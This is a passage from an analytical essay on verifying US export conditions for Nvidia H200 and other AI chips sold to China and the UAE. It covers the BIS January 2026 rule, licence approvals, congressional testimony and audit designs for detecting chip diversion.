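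d × h / (d × h + (1 − d) × w) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 27%

The check is fairly accurate, but nearly three-quarters of the flagged sites are honest because there are 49 honest sites for every dishonest one. The table follows 10,000 sites through a second check with the same error rates.

| Sites | Diverting | Honest | Share diverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged once | 180 | 490 | 27% |
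| Flagged twice, checks independent | 162 | 25 | 87% |
| Flagged twice, second check repeats half the false alarms | 162 | 245 | 40% |

The second check helps this much only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Bad internet routing can make a compliant site fail every timing test, but it does not affect an inspector who reads the chips' identities in person, so failing that inspection as well is much stronger evidence than failing another timing test.

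Requiring two alarms also makes the regulator miss more diverting sites, 38 of the 200 compared with 20 if it acted on one alarm. About 4% of the sites that the second check clears are still diverting, compared with about 0.2% of the sites that the first check never flagged, so a cleared site deserves closer attention than most.

The 2% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If the regulator already had grounds for suspicion, such as an order far too large for the buyer's power supply, the starting share might be 20%, and a single alarm would raise it to 82%.

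These probabilities can help match responses to evidence. One alarm justifies questions and an order to preserve records. Two independent alarms justify suspending new deliveries, but only temporarily and only if the buyer can contest the suspension quickly, because about one in eight suspended sites would be honest. Permanent exclusion or prosecution needs direct evidence, such as a serial number recovered in the wrong country.

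### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set terms of this kind for China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS reviews an application case by case if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions, and otherwise starts from a presumption of denial.

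| Condition | What the exporter provides | Can anyone verify it in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips perform as described | Test of a sample by an independent US laboratory | No need, since the test precedes export |
| Exports to China stay within 50% of US sales, by TPP | Its own shipment figures | No need, since BIS can check the exporter's books |
| No delay to American orders | Supply data | No need |
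| No military user or use | Its confirmation | Holder yes, by a visit; use hardly at all |
| Buyer screens its customers | A description of the procedures | Only with the buyer's customer records |
| Disclosure of remote users from China and seven other countries | A list of intended users | Only with account and usage records |
| No transfer of trained weights to undisclosed users | Verification, through the buyer if necessary | Almost impossible, since a copy leaves no gap |
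| Physical security | A description | Yes, by a visit |

The conditions BIS can verify well concern American supply and the chip's specifications, while those on misuse depend mainly on what the buyer tells the exporter. The volume cap also misses chips smuggled to China, because they do not appear in the exporter's figures.

BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. The rule sets no schedule of checks after delivery, does not require serial numbers, and does not specify who must explain a discrepancy. Its only specific sanction is for the testing laboratory, whose approval BIS can revoke at any time and for any reason. A false certification by the exporter would fall under the general penalties of export law.

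Individual licences may go further, since Nvidia describes its approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes", but BIS has not published those conditions. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of Semafor's account of the negotiations, officials drafted conditions that would have required sellers to know their buyers' cloud customers before shipping, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter reportedly called the cloud requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS said that it routinely works with companies on licence conditions and that four departments approve the final versions.

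According to the House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Nvidia also asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the draft, and he relayed the Chinese companies' position to the government. Consulting buyers is sensible when the terms need their cooperation, but it also let these companies argue against the checks they would later face. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of their changes.

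### What followed the approvals

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, called it "astonishing" that they accounted for more than 30% of the total. This criticism is somewhat weakened by the timing, because only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared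 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon had removed the other three in February and did not restore them until June. Being on the list also does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the export rules.

The applications, all of which stated a low risk of diversion, raise more direct doubts about the certifications. Many of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra or Beijing New Matrix as companies that might install the systems. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* reports that New York Times reporters visited both firms' offices in China and found them empty. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the firms "fake companies". A visit before approval would have raised the question of whether they were fronts, though an empty office does not prove it.

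Approval did not guarantee delivery. The committee's data listed major orders as not shipped, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Business Today reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it halted shipments. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips.

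There is no public record of a Chinese buyer breaching the January conditions, but there is little sign that anyone has looked. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said after Teter's closed interview on 2 December that Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on any H200 after it reached China. The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes Meeks's account, which also says that employees had used a company hotline to raise concerns about diversion. Two days before the interview, Nvidia had announced that it "will continue" checks at customer sites (Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*). Both statements could be true if Nvidia has been checking sites in other countries. Meeks is a critic of the sales and was summarising testimony that the public cannot read.

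Northwestern Polytechnical University bought four H200s in September and October, although it is on the Entity List and should not have received chips from a licensed sale. By then Nvidia was lawfully shipping H200s to China, and smugglers may have been bringing in others. If BIS had the serial numbers of every licensed chip, investigators could check the university's four chips against them to settle whether a licensed buyer had broken the terms. Without that baseline, they would have to work back through the sales records of Nvidia and each reseller.

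### The arrangement with the United Arab Emirates

The United States has relied more on who runs the chips in the United Arab Emirates than on what the buyer certifies. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, under an agreement that both governments helped shape. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on an Emirati court.

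In May 2025 the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would operate data centres. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the announcement did not specify.

The Emirati arrangement has two advantages over the terms for China. An American operator keeps the customer records and must produce them if a US court orders it to. The UAE also wants many more chips over many years, so the threat of suspension remains strong after each delivery. Chinese buyers have less to lose, because Beijing may block the next purchase anyway.

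The public knows less about the Emirati conditions than the Chinese ones, so outsiders cannot tell which breaches the Emirati terms define or how often anyone checks. An American operator may also be slow to report a problem because it has a commercial interest in its local partner, as Microsoft does in G42. If the Emirati government were behind a diversion, it could pressure the operator's staff.

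### Who checks, and who pays

Both the seller and the government have a stake in whether a buyer is found to have kept its word. Nvidia, for example, loses sales if it finds a breach. After interviewing Teter and Jensen Huang, Meeks said that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Nvidia had already announced the new post of chief compliance officer, reporting to a committee of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that on 30 November, a week after describing that arrangement, the company changed it so that the officer would report to Huang as well as the board.

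The US government collects a 25% tariff on the H200s, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, so it earns money from sales that it is supposed to stop if buyers misbehave. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that approvals sometimes went ahead over other agencies' objections. The allegations are anonymous, and the Commerce Department says that several agencies deliberate over its decisions.

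If BIS accredited private auditors, they could add capacity and some independence from both parties. The laboratories that test H200s before export are a limited precedent. They must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond their fees. But the exporter chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that wants repeat business has a reason to please the exporter.

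*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories in that group cut their pollution.

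BIS could copy the design of the Gujarat factory audits for chips by charging exporters a levy, assigning auditors by lot and re-inspecting a sample of sites. A levy of 0.1% on 75,000 chips at $30,000 each would raise $2.25 million, enough for many visits. The evidence from Gujarat may not carry over completely, because a data-centre operator can hide its customers from auditors in a way that a factory cannot hide its chimney.

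Auditors can also protect confidentiality by checking a buyer's customer list without passing it to the seller. The buyer could deposit fuller records under seal, which the auditor would open if two independent checks raised alarms.

The agreement should also settle what a supplier may learn about an investigation. In 2025, with Kessler's permission, Nvidia's Teter approached the Commerce Department agents investigating Megaspeed, who told him that sharing details of an open case would be "highly unusual". Nvidia says it was offering information and trying to help stop smuggling. An agreed one-way channel for handing over records would have let it do that without raising suspicions.

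### Conditions that China might not allow, and buyers who might leave

Critics of the H200 sales argue that the United States cannot enforce conditions on Chinese territory. BIS inspectors there depend on the Chinese government to arrange their visits, and a Chinese court will not punish a company for breaking American export law. If a buyer passes chips to a military laboratory, the United States can do little beyond refusing to supply it again.

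Critics underrate the value of an agreed response to a refusal. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would put a company on its Unverified List, which makes American exports to the company harder, if a government prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. By December Chinese officials had cooperated in enough checks for BIS to remove about two dozen Chinese organisations from the Unverified List, and several Russian ones had moved to the Entity List. The threat led to visits that inspectors had been unable to make. Those visits were still announced in advance and could not reveal what a chip had been computing, so the critics are largely right about detecting military use, though largely wrong about verifying location.

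Nvidia and others object that strict terms will send buyers to competitors. The H200 sales don't clearly test this objection. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips, so the published conditions did not deter it, but those conditions were weaker than the draft that Teter opposed. The Chinese government then approved few purchases, partly because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips, according to Dhar. Its suspicion of the arrangement, which sent chips through the United States for a security check, may also have contributed.

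Buyers will accept more intrusive terms if they badly need American chips and have no good alternative. Some Chinese buyers already pay well above the list price for smuggled chips that come without support. A lawful chip with an annual inspection might be a better deal for them, unless they plan to use it for something they want to hide from inspectors.
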